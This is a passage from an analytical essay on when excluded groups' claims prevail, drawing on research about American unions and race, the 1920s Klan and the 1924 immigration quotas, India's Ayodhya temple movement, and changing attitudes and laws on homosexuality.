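The Knights of Labor, an American union that peaked at more than 700,000 members in 1886, tried to organise nearly everyone but refused Chinese workers. It had perhaps 60,000 Black members and a similar number of women, though many of its local branches were segregated. Its leader, Terence Powderly, campaigned for Chinese exclusion, and in 1885 white miners in Rock Springs, Wyoming, many of them Knights, killed at least 28 Chinese miners.

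Split labour market theory explains much of this. Black workers and women were going to stay in the workforce, so the Knights needed them, while the 1882 exclusion law had shown that Americans could keep the Chinese out. It is less clear why Powderly and other easterners became so hostile when they had few Chinese competitors. Racism and the common belief that the Chinese were naturally servile seem to have had some influence apart from wage competition.

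Unions also learned that excluding Black workers could hurt them. During the steel strike of 1919, companies brought in tens of thousands of Black workers, many of whom had little reason to support unions that had kept them out. In the 1930s the unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) set out to organise every worker in a plant, whatever their job or race. A federal law of 1935 let workers choose a union by majority vote, so a union that ignored Black workers risked losing the election. At Ford's River Rouge plant in 1941, the auto workers' union sought help from the NAACP to win over thousands of Black employees, and it won the vote.

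White members did not always follow their union's leaders. In 1943 about 25,000 white workers at the Packard plant in Detroit walked out because the company had promoted three Black workers. The union's leaders opposed the walkout and got the strikers back to work, and the promoted workers kept their new jobs. In that sense, a union that needed Black members restrained its white members even when it had not persuaded them.

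### Does joining a union change minds?

In *Labor Unions and White Racial Politics*, the political scientists Frymer and Grumbach investigated whether union membership makes white workers less hostile to Black Americans. They used a standard measure of "racial resentment", based on questions such as whether Black people should overcome prejudice "without any special favors". In surveys from 2010 and 2012 with more than 60,000 white respondents, union members scored lower than non-members of similar age, education, income, sex and state, by about 5% of the scale.

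People who are less resentful might be more likely to take union jobs, so Frymer and Grumbach followed the same people over time in two other datasets. Between 2012 and 2016, white respondents who joined a union became less resentful than others by 4.1 to 4.8% of the scale, and a survey covering 2010 to 2014 gave about 5%. This is roughly equivalent to three in four new members moving one step on one of the survey's four questions, such as from "agree" to neutral. The true effect could plausibly be from about 2% to 7% of the scale.

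Frymer and Grumbach think union leaders have an incentive to reduce racial hostility because they need support from a diverse workforce. Unions also connect members to the Democratic Party, which has a similar incentive. Changes in income had no effect on resentment, so higher union pay probably does not explain the result. Contact between races does not seem to be enough either, since they found little or no evidence that joining the military reduced resentment. They would not expect segregationist unions of the past to have had the same effect.

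The study doesn't settle whether joining a union changes people's views, because someone who joins may also have changed job, colleagues or town, and any of these could have had that effect. People who left a union did not become noticeably more resentful, yet past members scored below non-members by only about half as much as current members did. The effect may fade slowly, or past and current members may have differed to begin with. Critics also argue that the resentment questions measure opposition to government help as well as prejudice. Using a question about warmth towards Black people instead, Frymer and Grumbach found that new members became warmer by about 3% of the scale, but the evidence for this was weaker.

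Other influences can outweigh even a real effect of this size. Frymer's earlier article *Race, Labor, and the Twentieth-Century American State* notes that large numbers of white union members voted for Richard Nixon and for George Wallace, a segregationist who ran for president in 1968. By then the merged AFL-CIO had endorsed the Civil Rights Act.

Suffering one injustice therefore does not reliably make people notice another, even when the victims work beside them. The CIO's experience suggests that they are more likely to include another group in their demands when they need its votes or its support in a strike. This gives defenders of contestation some support, since people who first cooperate out of interest may come to see each other as equals. But it also means that a group with little to offer, like the Chinese workers whom the Knights refused, can remain excluded however strong its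 case.

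## The second Ku Klux Klan and the Immigration Act of 1924

The Ku Klux Klan, like unions, campaigned against European immigration in the early 1920s. Its members were largely middle-class and believed they were defending Protestant morality. The Immigration Act of 1924 sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe through quotas that lasted until 1965. Supporters of the law based much of their case on factual claims, particularly about wages, so economists have been able to test some of them.

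### The Klan as a movement for moral reform

The first Klan terrorised freed slaves after the Civil War, and the federal government had broken it up by the mid-1870s. William Simmons, a former preacher, revived it in Georgia in 1915. It stayed small until 1920, when he hired two publicists, Edward Clarke and Elizabeth Tyler. According to *Hatred and Profits* (Fryer and Levitt, 2011), the publicists kept $8 of every $10 joining fee and sent out more than 1,000 recruiters to play on whatever prejudice was strongest in each area. Estimates of the Klan's peak membership in 1924 range from 1.5 million to 4 million, though the highest figures come from its own leaders. In Indiana, the Klan's own 1925 census counted about 162,000 members, or 18% of those eligible to join.

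Only native-born white Protestants could join the Klan. Members wanted the police to enforce Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that began in 1920, and they campaigned against gambling, prostitution and corrupt officials. They also supported public schools, partly because they suspected Catholic schools of teaching children to obey the Pope rather than the Constitution. In 1922, Oregon's voters passed a Klan-backed law requiring nearly all children to attend public school. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1925, before it took effect.

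Women had their own organisation, the Women of the Ku Klux Klan, founded in 1923 and based in Little Rock, Arkansas. According to Lumen Learning, it soon had chapters in all 48 states and often attracted women who were already campaigning for Prohibition. In BuzzFeed News' *How Women In The KKK Were Instrumental To Its Rise*, the historian Linda Gordon writes that some Klanswomen saw political activism as a female responsibility and came to resent men's attempts to control them. She calls this "bigoted feminism". These women had won the vote only a few years earlier, and some used it to try to reduce the influence of Catholics and Jews.

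Much of what the Klan did was legal and public. It held parades and picnics, endorsed candidates and organised boycotts of Catholic and Jewish shops. But masked members also burned crosses and, especially in the South and Southwest, kidnapped and flogged people, including white Protestants whom they accused of bootlegging or adultery. Victims could not always count on the police. Fryer and Levitt found seven Klansmen on the police force in Bowling Green, Ohio, which probably had fewer than ten officers, although they estimate that less than 1% of police officers in Pennsylvania and Colorado belonged to the Klan.

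*Class, Race, and Urban Politics* (2005) reviews a debate over whether the second Klan was a mainstream "civic populism" or a more racist reaction to change. It could easily have been both, since a member might sincerely want honest government and also think Catholics were incapable of it. His sincerity would be very weak evidence that his demands were just.

### Who joined and what they achieved

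Fryer and Levitt collected the names of more than 55,000 Klansmen from membership lists, application forms and orders for robes, and matched as many as they could to census records. In most of the places they studied, members were more literate than other men and less likely to do unskilled work. Professionals were overrepresented in some places, but not in Athens, Georgia, or in Pennsylvania. Robert Duffus, a reporter of the time quoted in Chicago magazine, described Chicago's Klansmen as mainly small shopkeepers, clerks and "clingers to the edges of professions".

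In *The Rise of the Ku Klux Klan*, the sociologist Rory McVeigh argues that such people joined because their standing was losing value. In his theory, people trade their labour, votes and social esteem for things they want, and what they offer loses value when more people offer it or fewer people want it. In the early 1920s, crop prices collapsed, large factories used immigrant labour to undersell small producers, and new voters diluted the political influence of native-born Protestants. In *The Politics of Losing*, McVeigh and Estep liken these Klan members to the white Americans who supported Donald Trump almost a century later.

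This explains why fairly comfortable people would join a protest movement, and it fits Railton's observation that groups often revolt when they lose something they are used to having. But census records of a man's occupation don't show whether his position was getting worse. In the Pennsylvania counties where the Klan was strong, the foreign-born share of the population had been falling relative to other counties since before the Klan arrived, so members there were probably not reacting simply to a local influx of immigrants.

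Fryer and Levitt put more weight on salesmanship. A recruiter earned $4 for each new member, and D. C. Stephenson, who led the Klan in Indiana, received nearly $2.5 million a year in 2006 dollars. These incentives help explain why the Klan grew so fast, although recruiters could profit only from prejudices that people already had or were willing to adopt.

It collapsed even faster. In March 1925 Stephenson kidnapped and raped Madge Oberholtzer, who died soon afterwards, and that November a jury convicted him of second-degree murder. Members left in large numbers, and by 1930 only about 30,000 remained nationwide. The scandal discredited a leader who had posed as a defender of "Protestant womanhood", but it did not refute any of the Klan's claims about immigrants.

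Fryer and Levitt used the Klan's collapse as a natural experiment. Nativist feeling probably faded more slowly than the Klan did, so a sudden change in Klan strongholds after 1925 would suggest that the organisation itself had mattered. They found few signs of this. Indiana counties where the share of men in the Klan was 10 percentage points higher swung about 2.2 points further towards the Republicans between 1920 and 1924, and this gain shrank after the trial. But Illinois, which had much less Klan activity, followed a very similar path. In Indiana, the same difference in membership was associated with a fall in the black share of the population from 3% to about 2.91%, and the Klan did not appear to drive immigrants away.

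These figures may understate the Klan's influence. Stephenson worked inside the Republican Party and forced many of his opponents off its ticket in 1924. Replacing one Republican with another need not change the party's share of the vote. Klan-backed candidates won the governorship of Indiana and 11 of the state's 13 seats in the House of Representatives. Lynchings also fell while the Klan was growing, but nobody kept comparable records of floggings and threats.

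Still, the Klan did little with the power it won in Indiana. Its allies introduced bills to bar nuns in religious dress from teaching in public schools, to require Bible reading in those schools, and to make public and private schools use the same textbooks. The only education bill in its programme that passed required students to study the United States Constitution.

### The quota laws

Congress had tried to restrict European immigration long before the Klan revived. It passed a literacy test in the 1890s, which President Cleveland vetoed, and enacted one in 1917. By then so many Europeans could read that the test excluded few of them. In 1921, when the Klan had only just begun to grow quickly, Congress introduced temporary quotas for each country. The Immigration Act of 1924 made the system permanent and changed the formula:

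1921 quota = 3% of the country's natives living in the United States in 1910

1924 quota = 2% of the country's natives living in the United States in 1890

Changing the census year had a much larger effect than changing the percentage, because most immigration from southern and eastern Europe came after 1890. The census counted about 1.34 million Italian-born residents in 1910 but only about 183,000 in 1890. Italy's quota under these formulas fell from about 40,000 a year to under 4,000. If Congress had cut the percentage but kept 1910 as the base, Italy would still have had about 27,000 places. Germany lost much less, because most of its emigrants had arrived earlier.

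*The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) reports that southern and eastern Europeans fell from 70% of all immigrants in the 1910s to 15% after 1924. The Act also barred nearly all Asians, but it set no quotas for Canada, Mexico or the rest of the Americas. Immigration from these countries in the 1920s was four times its level in the 1900s.

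Supporters of the law wanted it for different reasons. Unions expected it to raise wages. Eugenicists, who hoped to improve the population by controlling who had children, claimed that the newer immigrants were biologically inferior. One of them, Harry Laughlin, advised the House immigration committee. The economist Irving Fisher thought unrestricted immigration might well be economically advantageous, but in 1921 he called "race and eugenics" the core of the problem (Tabellini, 2019, *Gifts of the Immigrants, Woes of the Natives*). Farmers, who wanted immigrant labour, lobbied against quotas.

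The Klan supported the Act too, but Congress would probably have passed it anyway. The House approved it by 323 votes to 71 and the Senate by 62 to 6, and both had voted to restrict immigration before the Klan had much political influence. The quotas also stayed in force for almost forty years after the Klan collapsed.

### What immigration did to American workers

In 1924 it was reasonable to claim that immigrants took jobs and lowered wages. Large numbers of immigrants had arrived around the recessions of 1907, 1913–14 and 1919, and some economists of the time believed that immigration held wages down. Comparing cities with many immigrants to cities with few is not enough to test the claim, because immigrants tend to choose places where work is plentiful.

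Tabellini dealt with this problem by predicting how many immigrants each of 180 cities would receive between 1910 and 1930. New arrivals usually joined people from their own country, so a city that had many Italians in 1900 would receive more of the Italians who came later. The First World War and the quotas then cut immigration from some countries much more than from others, for reasons that had little to do with conditions in any particular city.

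He found that when recent immigrants increased by 5 percentage points relative to a city's population, the employment rate of US-born men rose by 1.4 points. Manufacturing wages did not fall significantly. Immigrants allowed factories to expand, and many US-born workers moved into better jobs that required English or that employers would not give to foreigners. Some workers may still have lost out, and the economist Claudia Goldin had earlier found that wages fell where immigration was growing.

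Yet the same cities turned against immigration. The 5-point increase reduced public spending per person by about 5% and property tax rates by about 7.5%. It also lowered the presidential vote share of the Democrats, who had more support among immigrants, by about 2 points. Members of Congress from cities with large increases in immigration were also more likely to vote for the 1924 Act. Tabellini considers this last result only suggestive, because he could not follow the same cities through several votes on the Act.

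He found that immigrants from Protestant countries had much the same economic effects as Catholic and Jewish immigrants, but only Catholic and Jewish immigration led cities to cut spending and elect more conservative members of Congress. If competition for jobs had been the main reason for the backlash, Protestant immigrants should have provoked it as well.

Abramitzky and colleagues asked instead whether US-born workers gained when the immigrants stopped coming. For example, two areas might each have a population that is 20% foreign-born, all Italian in one and all German in the other. The quotas would cut off new arrivals to the first area but barely affect the second, so if immigration had been holding wages down, wages should then rise faster in the first. The researchers made this kind of comparison across 460 local labour markets, using censuses from 1900, 1910 and 1930.

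| Type of area | How it adjusted to losing immigrants | Income of US-born men who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | Workers arrived from elsewhere in the US, Canada and Mexico | No detectable change |
| Rural | Farmers switched to crops that needed less labour | No detectable change |
| Mining | The industry shrank | No detectable change |

In urban areas, each percentage point of exposure to the quotas meant about 1.5 fewer new immigrants from restricted countries per 100 residents, but about 2.6 more people from other groups moved in. Employers could therefore replace the missing Europeans without permanently paying more. *The Effects of Immigration on the Economy* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported that the earnings of US-born workers declined. The later version reports only that these workers did not benefit.

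Even this claim has limits. The census did not ask about income until 1940, so Abramitzky and colleagues estimated each man's income from his occupation, age and state. Their measure would miss a bricklayer's raise if he remained a bricklayer. Separate figures for manufacturing suggest that average wages rose by about 1% for each percentage-point fall in the foreign-born share, but this result is only marginally significant and the average includes immigrant workers. The method also compares areas with each other, so it could miss a wage increase that was equal across the whole country.

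The restrictionists' economic claim was therefore more defensible than their racial one, and it may have been true for some factory workers. But there is little evidence that the quotas benefited US-born workers in general, and Tabellini's results suggest that immigration had been helping many of them.

### Forty-one years to undo a mistake

Some of the errors came to light quickly. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used army intelligence tests to argue that southern and eastern Europeans were less intelligent than northern ones. He withdrew the argument in 1930, conceding that the tests could not support such comparisons, but the quotas stayed in force. By 1939, some 300,000 people, most of them Jews trying to escape the Nazis, were waiting for about 27,000 places a year under the German quota.

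In 1952 Congress renewed the national quotas over President Truman's veto. It abolished them in 1965, in an act named after Emanuel Celler, a Brooklyn congressman who had voted against the 1924 Act in his first term. By then Italian, Polish and Jewish Americans were an important group of voters. The quotas embarrassed the United States abroad during the Cold War, and they were hard to defend a year after the Civil Rights Act. Opponents of the quotas had gained better arguments and greater leverage at the same time, so it is difficult to say which persuaded Congress.

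The long delay is easier to explain. Most of the people the law harmed lived abroad and could not vote, strike or march in the United States. Like any policy of exclusion that works, the law also kept out some of the people who would have contested it, which slowed the growth of the communities most likely to oppose it.

Opinion among citizens can change much faster than this. In June 2025, a few months into a new Trump administration that had promised mass deportations, Gallup found that 30% of Americans wanted less immigration, down from 55% a year earlier, and a record 79% considered immigration good for the country. Some people may have recoiled from the administration's methods, while others may have worried less because crossings at the Mexican border had fallen sharply. In Britain, by contrast, net migration fell by about half in 2024, yet Reform UK, which campaigns for much lower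 immigration, won 677 council seats in May 2025. Voters may not have noticed the fall, or may have cared more about the small boats still crossing the Channel.

### Restriction without the false premises

A restrictionist can give up every claim about race and wages and still argue that a people has the right to decide whom it admits. The philosopher Michael Walzer defends a view of this kind in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He thinks that choosing new members is central to self-government, and that communities could not keep a distinct character without some control over entry. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman appeals to freedom of association. A person may turn down a marriage proposal without showing that the suitor is inferior, and Wellman thinks a state may likewise turn down immigrants.

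A second argument, from social cohesion, is that people may be less willing to pay for schools and sewers when they feel little connection with the other people who will use them. Tabellini's finding that cities cut spending as immigration increased gives this some support. A restrictionist could add that the pause after 1924 gave Italians, Poles and Jews time to integrate, so their later success doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary, and we can't observe how they would have fared without it.

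Cities cut spending only in response to Catholic and Jewish immigrants, which is a problem for the cohesion argument. If native Protestants' prejudice caused the cuts, the argument treats their unwillingness to share with a group as a reason to keep that group out. Slower immigration might still have been sensible if the prejudice was real and hard to change, but the burden would have fallen on people who had done nothing wrong.

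The argument from self-determination is stronger, though it supports a limit on total numbers much better than the formula of 1924. Congress could have admitted fewer people just by lowering the percentage, but it moved the base year to 1890 to change who came. Italian and Jewish Americans were already part of the people whose self-determination was at stake, yet Congress treated their relatives as a threat to it. From 1929, a new formula divided about 150,000 places a year according to the national origins of the 1920 population. This was supposed to make immigration mirror the nation, but the law required officials to leave the descendants of slaves out of the calculation.

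## The Ayodhya temple movement in India

The Ayodhya temple movement in India lasted long enough to reach its aim, unlike the second Klan, which collapsed within a few years of its peak. From 1984, Hindu nationalists campaigned to build a temple to the god Ram on the site of a mosque in Ayodhya, a town in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. A crowd destroyed the mosque in 1992, the Supreme Court awarded the land to the Hindu side in 2019, and the temple opened in 2024. Although Hindus make up about 80% of India's population and Muslims about 14%, the movement presented Hindus as victims of unequal treatment, and many of its demands sounded like calls for equality before the law.

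### From the mosque to the temple

A commander of the Mughal emperor Babur built the mosque in about 1528. Many Hindus believe it stood on Ram's birthplace. By the nineteenth century Hindus and Muslims both worshipped at the site and sometimes fought over it, so in the late 1850s the British put a wall between the mosque and an outer courtyard where Hindus prayed. One night in December 1949, Hindus placed an idol of Ram inside the mosque. Officials closed the building, and Muslims could no longer use it.

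In 1984 the Vishva Hindu Parishad (VHP), or World Hindu Council, started a campaign to reclaim the site. A judge opened it to Hindu worshippers in 1986, and the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party founded in 1980, soon took up the cause. In August 1990 the national government announced that it would reserve 27% of its jobs for lower castes, which set Hindus against each other. The next month the BJP's president, L. K. Advani, set out for Ayodhya in a van decorated as Ram's chariot. He led his procession, or yatra, across northern India for four weeks, holding rallies that mixed worship with politics. Then a state government run by a rival party arrested him. Volunteers marched on the mosque anyway, and police shot several of them dead.

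In 1991 the BJP won power in Uttar Pradesh. Its chief minister, Kalyan Singh, assured the Supreme Court that he would protect the mosque. On 6 December 1992, after speeches by BJP and VHP leaders, a huge crowd tore the mosque down within hours. Singh had ordered the police not to shoot. At least 2,000 people died in the riots that followed, most of them Muslims. In 2002 a fire on a train killed 59 people, many of them volunteers returning from Ayodhya, and riots in Gujarat then killed at least a thousand more, again mostly Muslims.

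Narendra Modi, who governed Gujarat at the time, became prime minister in 2014 and led the temple's consecration on 22 January 2024. A few months later the BJP lost the parliamentary seat that includes Ayodhya, even though the movement's victory was popular. By October 2026 builders had nearly finished the complex, including a victory pillar and a martyrs' memorial, according to Hindustan Times' *Ram temple complex work nears finish, 148 of 150 projects completed*.

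### Competing complaints of unfairness

The movement's supporters said Babur had destroyed a temple to make way for the mosque, as Muslim conquerors had done elsewhere. Advani began his procession at Somnath, where an invader had destroyed a famous temple in 1025 and Hindus had rebuilt it soon after independence. Supporters wanted to repair the same kind of humiliation by building a temple at Ayodhya.

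They also accused the Congress party, which had governed India for most of its independent history, of "pseudo-secularism", meaning that it favoured minorities to win their votes. Their best example was the case of Shah Bano, a Muslim woman whose husband had divorced her when she was 62. In 1985 the Supreme Court ordered him to support her under a law that applied to everyone. Muslim leaders objected, and in 1986 the Congress government passed an act that most people then read as limiting a Muslim husband's duty to support his ex-wife to about three months after the divorce. Hindu nationalists asked why one religion should have its own rules. They wanted a single civil code for marriage, divorce and inheritance, which India's constitution directs the state to work towards.

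According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), the Muslim parties argued that Babur had built the mosque on vacant land and that Muslims had prayed there until intruders desecrated it in 1949. They also argued that even if a temple had once stood there, centuries of open possession had made the site theirs. They were asking for the protection the law gives any owner against trespassers.

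Secular critics objected to holding Muslims alive today responsible for the actions of a sixteenth-century emperor, and thought the state should not take the majority's side in a religious dispute. A week after the demolition, the Allahabad High Court cancelled the state government's acquisition of 2.77 acres around the mosque. Bar & Bench's *Demolition of mosques* quotes the judges' warning that the crisis had put citizens' equality before the law in question. Both sides therefore appealed to equality, the Hindu nationalists to oppose a separate family law and the critics to oppose a state that deferred to the majority.

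### Votes and riots along the road

Blakeslee (2013), in *Three Essays on Development and the Political Economy of South Asia*, measured how Advani's procession affected the 1991 election. The organisers chose a route through large cities to get national publicity. The procession passed through smaller places only because they lay between these cities, so Blakeslee could compare them with similar places that it missed. The procession crossed 57 of the 497 constituencies in his sample. He left out the largest cities, and in a stricter test he also removed every other city that might have determined the route.

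After adjusting for state and earlier voting, he found that the procession raised the BJP's vote share by about 5 to 6 percentage points and its chance of winning a seat by 10 to 13 points. Midway through the election, an assassin killed the Congress leader, Rajiv Gandhi, which brought his party widespread sympathy. In places the BJP had contested before, the procession's effect was 8 to 9 points where people voted before the killing and almost nothing where they voted after it.

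The results are fairly robust. The BJP had already been stronger along the route in 1989, but that difference disappears after adjusting for the state and for earlier voting. Adjusting for how many people lived near main roads changed the results little. Adjusting for urbanisation weakened them most, cutting the estimate from about 5 points to about 3 in constituencies the party had contested before.

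The procession also raised the likelihood of a Hindu-Muslim riot by about 9 percentage points. This estimate accounts for earlier riots, which matters because the procession passed through places already prone to them. Blakeslee found that the procession won the most votes where Muslims were a large share of the population, and won none where their share was small. Voters with many Muslim neighbours knew no more than anyone else about what Babur's men had done in 1528. The procession seems to have worked by making people feel threatened or by giving an existing local rivalry a national meaning, and neither has much to do with who had the better claim to the site.

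The procession's direct effect on the national result was small. Blakeslee credits it with about six of the BJP's 120 seats. The party's share of the national vote rose from 11% in 1989 to 20% in 1991, and a gain of 5.7 points in 57 constituencies would explain only about 0.6 of those 9 points. The BJP also contested many more seats than before. Newspapers and television carried the procession to people who never saw it in person, and a comparison between places cannot measure the effect of that coverage.

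Blakeslee also reports that over the next ten years, areas within 10 km of the route gained more electricity, drinking water and schools than other areas, though he regards this result as only suggestive. He wonders whether the campaign helped Hindus of different castes to cooperate. If it did, the benefit came from a solidarity that excluded Muslims.

Other researchers have asked whether the riots themselves won votes. This is hard to measure because riots may break out where the BJP is already gaining. To get around this problem, Iyer and Shrivastava (2015), in *Religious Riots and Electoral Politics in India*, used variation in the weekday of Hindu festivals, which is set by a lunar calendar. When a major festival falls on a Friday, the Muslim holy day, processions and worshippers compete for the same streets and riots become more likely. Using data from 16 states from 1981 to 2001, they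 estimate that a riot in the year before a state election raised the BJP's vote share by 5 to 7 percentage points. This estimate may be too high, because a tense Friday might also win the BJP some votes without any recorded riot.

Gareth Nellis, Michael Weaver and Steven Rosenzweig found a much smaller effect. According to SabrangIndia's *Had Congress Lost Closely-Fought MLA Seats (1960-2000)*, they linked each riot to a gain of 0.8 points for the BJP or its predecessor and a loss of 1.3 points for Congress. The studies at least agree that violence in India helped the party of the Hindu majority. In Wasow's study of 1968, violence by black protesters reduced support for the party more sympathetic to their cause. Majority voters in both countries seem to have turned to the party that promised to protect them, regardless of which group had suffered most.

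### What the court decided and what it condemned

In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the 1,500-square-yard site between two Hindu parties and a Muslim one. Nobody had asked for a division, and in November 2019 five Supreme Court judges unanimously overturned it. Several of their findings went against the temple movement.

| Argument or act | What the Supreme Court held |
|---|---|
| Hindus' belief that Ram was born at the site | Sincere and old, but not proof of ownership |
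| Remains of an earlier building, probably Hindu | Not a basis for deciding ownership |
| Wrongs committed by past rulers | Outside the courts' power, unless present law provides a remedy |
| Placing the idol in the mosque in 1949 | Wrongly drove Muslims out |
| Demolition of the mosque in 1992 | "An egregious violation of the rule of law" |
| Possession of the site before 1949 | Hindus had the stronger evidence |

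The quotation about the demolition comes from Kini's *Babri Mosque Demolition An Egregious Violation Of The Rule Of Law* (2019). The crowd had defied court orders from 1989 and 1991 to leave the site as it was (Lokmat Times, *Babri Masjid demolition was violation of law, says SC*, 2019).

The court decided the case on possession. The judges thought it clear that Hindus had kept worshipping in the outer courtyard after the British built the wall, and probable that they had worshipped in the inner one before that. The Muslim parties had no evidence that they alone had held the inner courtyard before 1857. The court treated the site as a single property, so it gave all of it to the Hindu side, under a trust that the government would set up. It also ordered the government to give Muslims five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya, because they had lost their mosque by unlawful means. The new mosque, in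 a village some 25 km from the temple, was still being planned in 2025.

Critics reply that the Supreme Court of India required more proof from Muslims than from Hindus. The court accepted that the building had been a mosque for more than 450 years, yet it wanted proof that Muslims had held the inside exclusively, which Hindus had never done either. One of the earliest records of Muslim prayer that the court cites is a complaint from 1860 that Hindus blew conch shells during the call to prayer, which suggests that both groups were using the site. The judges argued that a civil court has to choose the better-supported claim even when the evidence is poor, and that dividing so small a plot would not have brought lasting peace. These are reasonable arguments for giving the site to one side, but they don't explain why the gap in the Muslims' evidence should count for so much.

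No one was punished much for the demolition, either. In 2020 a trial court acquitted all 32 surviving defendants, including Advani, of conspiring to destroy the mosque. The Supreme Court had jailed Kalyan Singh for one day in 1994, but for allowing building work at the site some months before the demolition.

A case from Delhi suggests that being Hindu was not enough to win a dispute over a temple site. In August 2019 the authorities demolished a temple to Ravidas, a saint revered by many Dalits, members of the lowest castes. The Leaflet's *A cautionary tale of two judgements* reports that land records showed the worshippers in possession from 1959, but the Supreme Court sided with a government agency that said the government had acquired the land in 1962. The legal questions differed from those in the Ayodhya case, so the comparison proves little about bias. But the Ravidas worshippers had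 less political influence than the Ayodhya movement, and their long possession of the land helped them less in court.

### A majority that asks for equal treatment

A demand for one civil code would pass the universalizability test, which requires claimants to accept their rule for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. It also addresses an injustice to Muslim women. Parliament reformed Hindu family law in the 1950s but left Muslim law largely alone, so a Muslim man may still have several wives in most of India. Many feminists once supported a common code for the sake of Muslim women. Opponents who defend separate laws on grounds of minority rights have to explain why these women should be worse off under them.

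The difficulty comes when the general demand turns into particular laws. In January 2025 Uttarakhand, which the BJP governs, introduced a code that it calls uniform but that exempts tribal communities. Under a 2019 national law, a Muslim man can be imprisoned for up to three years for declaring an instant divorce, while a Hindu man who abandons his wife faces no comparable penalty. Supporters of a single code also say little about the tax advantages of Hindu joint families. Muslims therefore have some reason to doubt that a single code would treat them equally, though this doesn't refute the case for equal family law.

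The complaint about favouritism is also partly true, since the 1986 act was a concession to conservative Muslim leaders. But Blakeslee thinks Congress leaders were probably behind the reopening of the site to Hindus at about the same time, so the party was courting both religions. Muslims gained little from any favouritism. A government committee reported in 2006 that they held about 3% of posts in the elite Indian Administrative Service, although they were more than 13% of the population.

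The historical grievance is the hardest to assess. People can sincerely feel humiliated by something nobody alive did, and a rule that communities may recover holy places seized by conquerors applies to any community. At Bodh Gaya, where the Buddha is said to have reached enlightenment, Buddhists have been protesting against a 1949 law that gives Hindus half the ordinary seats on the temple's management committee. Anyone who relied on that rule at Ayodhya should be willing to hear the Buddhists' case. In 1991 Parliament tried to prevent an endless series of such claims by passing an act that fixed the religious character of every place of worship, except the one at Ayodhya, as it stood at independence in 1947. A BJP politician has since challenged the act, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts to accept no new suits over places of worship while it considers the challenge.

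The movement appealed to general principles, but it insisted on building at the exact spot where the mosque stood. Hindus could have had a large temple next to the mosque, while Muslims would lose their mosque if the movement won. The claim was therefore exclusionary in effect, even though many of the people who made it thought they were ending a disadvantage of their own.

### How much the victory proves

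Hindu nationalists had far more leverage than their opponents. They could appeal to four fifths of the electorate, and they controlled the state government that was supposed to guard the mosque. A group in that position could expect to win many disputes whether or not it was right, so its success in elections and at the site is weak evidence that its claims had merit. Blakeslee's results weaken that evidence further, because the procession won votes from people who happened to live along its route.

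The movement also made several claims of unequal merit. There was strong evidence that Hindus had worshipped in the outer courtyard, and the argument for equal family law deserves a serious answer. The claim to the whole site was weaker, and the claim of a right to take it by force had no merit. Yet the temple, the demand that most readily united Hindu voters, is nearly complete, while India still has no national civil code, for which the movement had a better argument.

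A court victory should be better evidence that a side is right, because judges have to give reasons that anyone can examine and are not supposed to consider how many supporters each side has. Their reasons do support part of the Hindu case. But by 2019 the mosque was gone, and the judges were deciding the future of an empty plot with a makeshift shrine on it. If the mosque had still been standing, giving the whole site to the Hindu side for a temple would have meant letting it demolish a building that the court held had been wrongly taken from Muslims. It is hard to believe that the judges would have done that as readily, and if they would not have, then the demolition, a crime they condemned, helped the Hindu side win the case.

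## The worldwide shift in attitudes and law on homosexuality

Gay and lesbian people, unlike the supporters of the Ayodhya movement, are a small minority in every country, and for most of the twentieth century nearly all of them had to hide. Yet since the 1960s dozens of countries have stopped punishing gay sex, and in many of them most people no longer think it wrong. When a group with so few votes wins in so many places, people may have recognised that its claim is just. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a more general version of this argument, inferring from the worldwide spread of liberal values that liberalism is true.

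### Surveys and laws

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In Britain, the share who answered 8 or more rose from about 12% in 1981 to about 66% in 2022. The Pew Research Center asks whether society should accept homosexuality. Between 2002 and 2019 the share who said yes rose from 25% to 44% in South Korea and from 33% to 54% in South Africa, but in Nigeria it was still 7% in 2019.

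Acceptance has also fallen at times. During the AIDS panic, the share of Britons who thought same-sex relations were always or mostly wrong rose from 62% in 1983 to 74% in 1987, before a long decline. In the United States, Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage grew from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then slipped to 68% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 55% to 41% between 2022 and 2025.

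ILGA World, a federation of LGBT organisations, counted 92 countries that criminalised same-sex relations in 2006 and about 65 in late 2025. The total has barely changed since 2023, because new bans have offset repeals. Nearly 40 countries now let same-sex couples marry. The Netherlands was the first, in 2001.

| Date | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Thailand | Same-sex couples began to marry |
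| March 2025 | Trinidad and Tobago | An appeal court restored a ban on gay sex that a judge had struck down in 2018 |
| March 2025 | Hungary | Parliament let the police ban Pride marches |
| July 2025 | Saint Lucia | A court struck down the ban on gay sex |
| September 2025 | Burkina Faso | The transitional parliament made homosexuality a crime for the first time |
| November 2025 | European Union | The EU's top court told member states to recognise same-sex marriages that their citizens had contracted in other member states |
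| March 2026 | Senegal | Parliament voted to double the maximum prison sentence to ten years |

### From shared values to moral truth

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. By this definition, he says, nearly every ethicist today is a liberal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

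1. Over the centuries, and especially the last two, people in almost every society have become more liberal on many separate issues, such as slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage.
2. Biology cannot explain this trend.
3. Culture alone cannot explain why so many societies moved in the same direction on so many issues.
4. If liberalism is true and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, a trend of this kind is what we should expect.
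5. The best explanation is therefore that liberalism is true.

The second premise is fairly secure. Values have changed much too fast for natural selection to explain the change. The decline of racism in America, for example, did not result from racists having fewer children. Humans have also lived in rich societies too briefly to have evolved a gene that makes people liberal only when their society is rich, although such a gene is possible in principle.

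The argument depends more on the third premise. Huemer accepts that most people learn their values from their culture, but asks why the culture changed. Industrialisation might have made slavery unprofitable, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had made torture, conquest and male-only voting unpopular at about the same time, when all these changes fit a single moral outlook.

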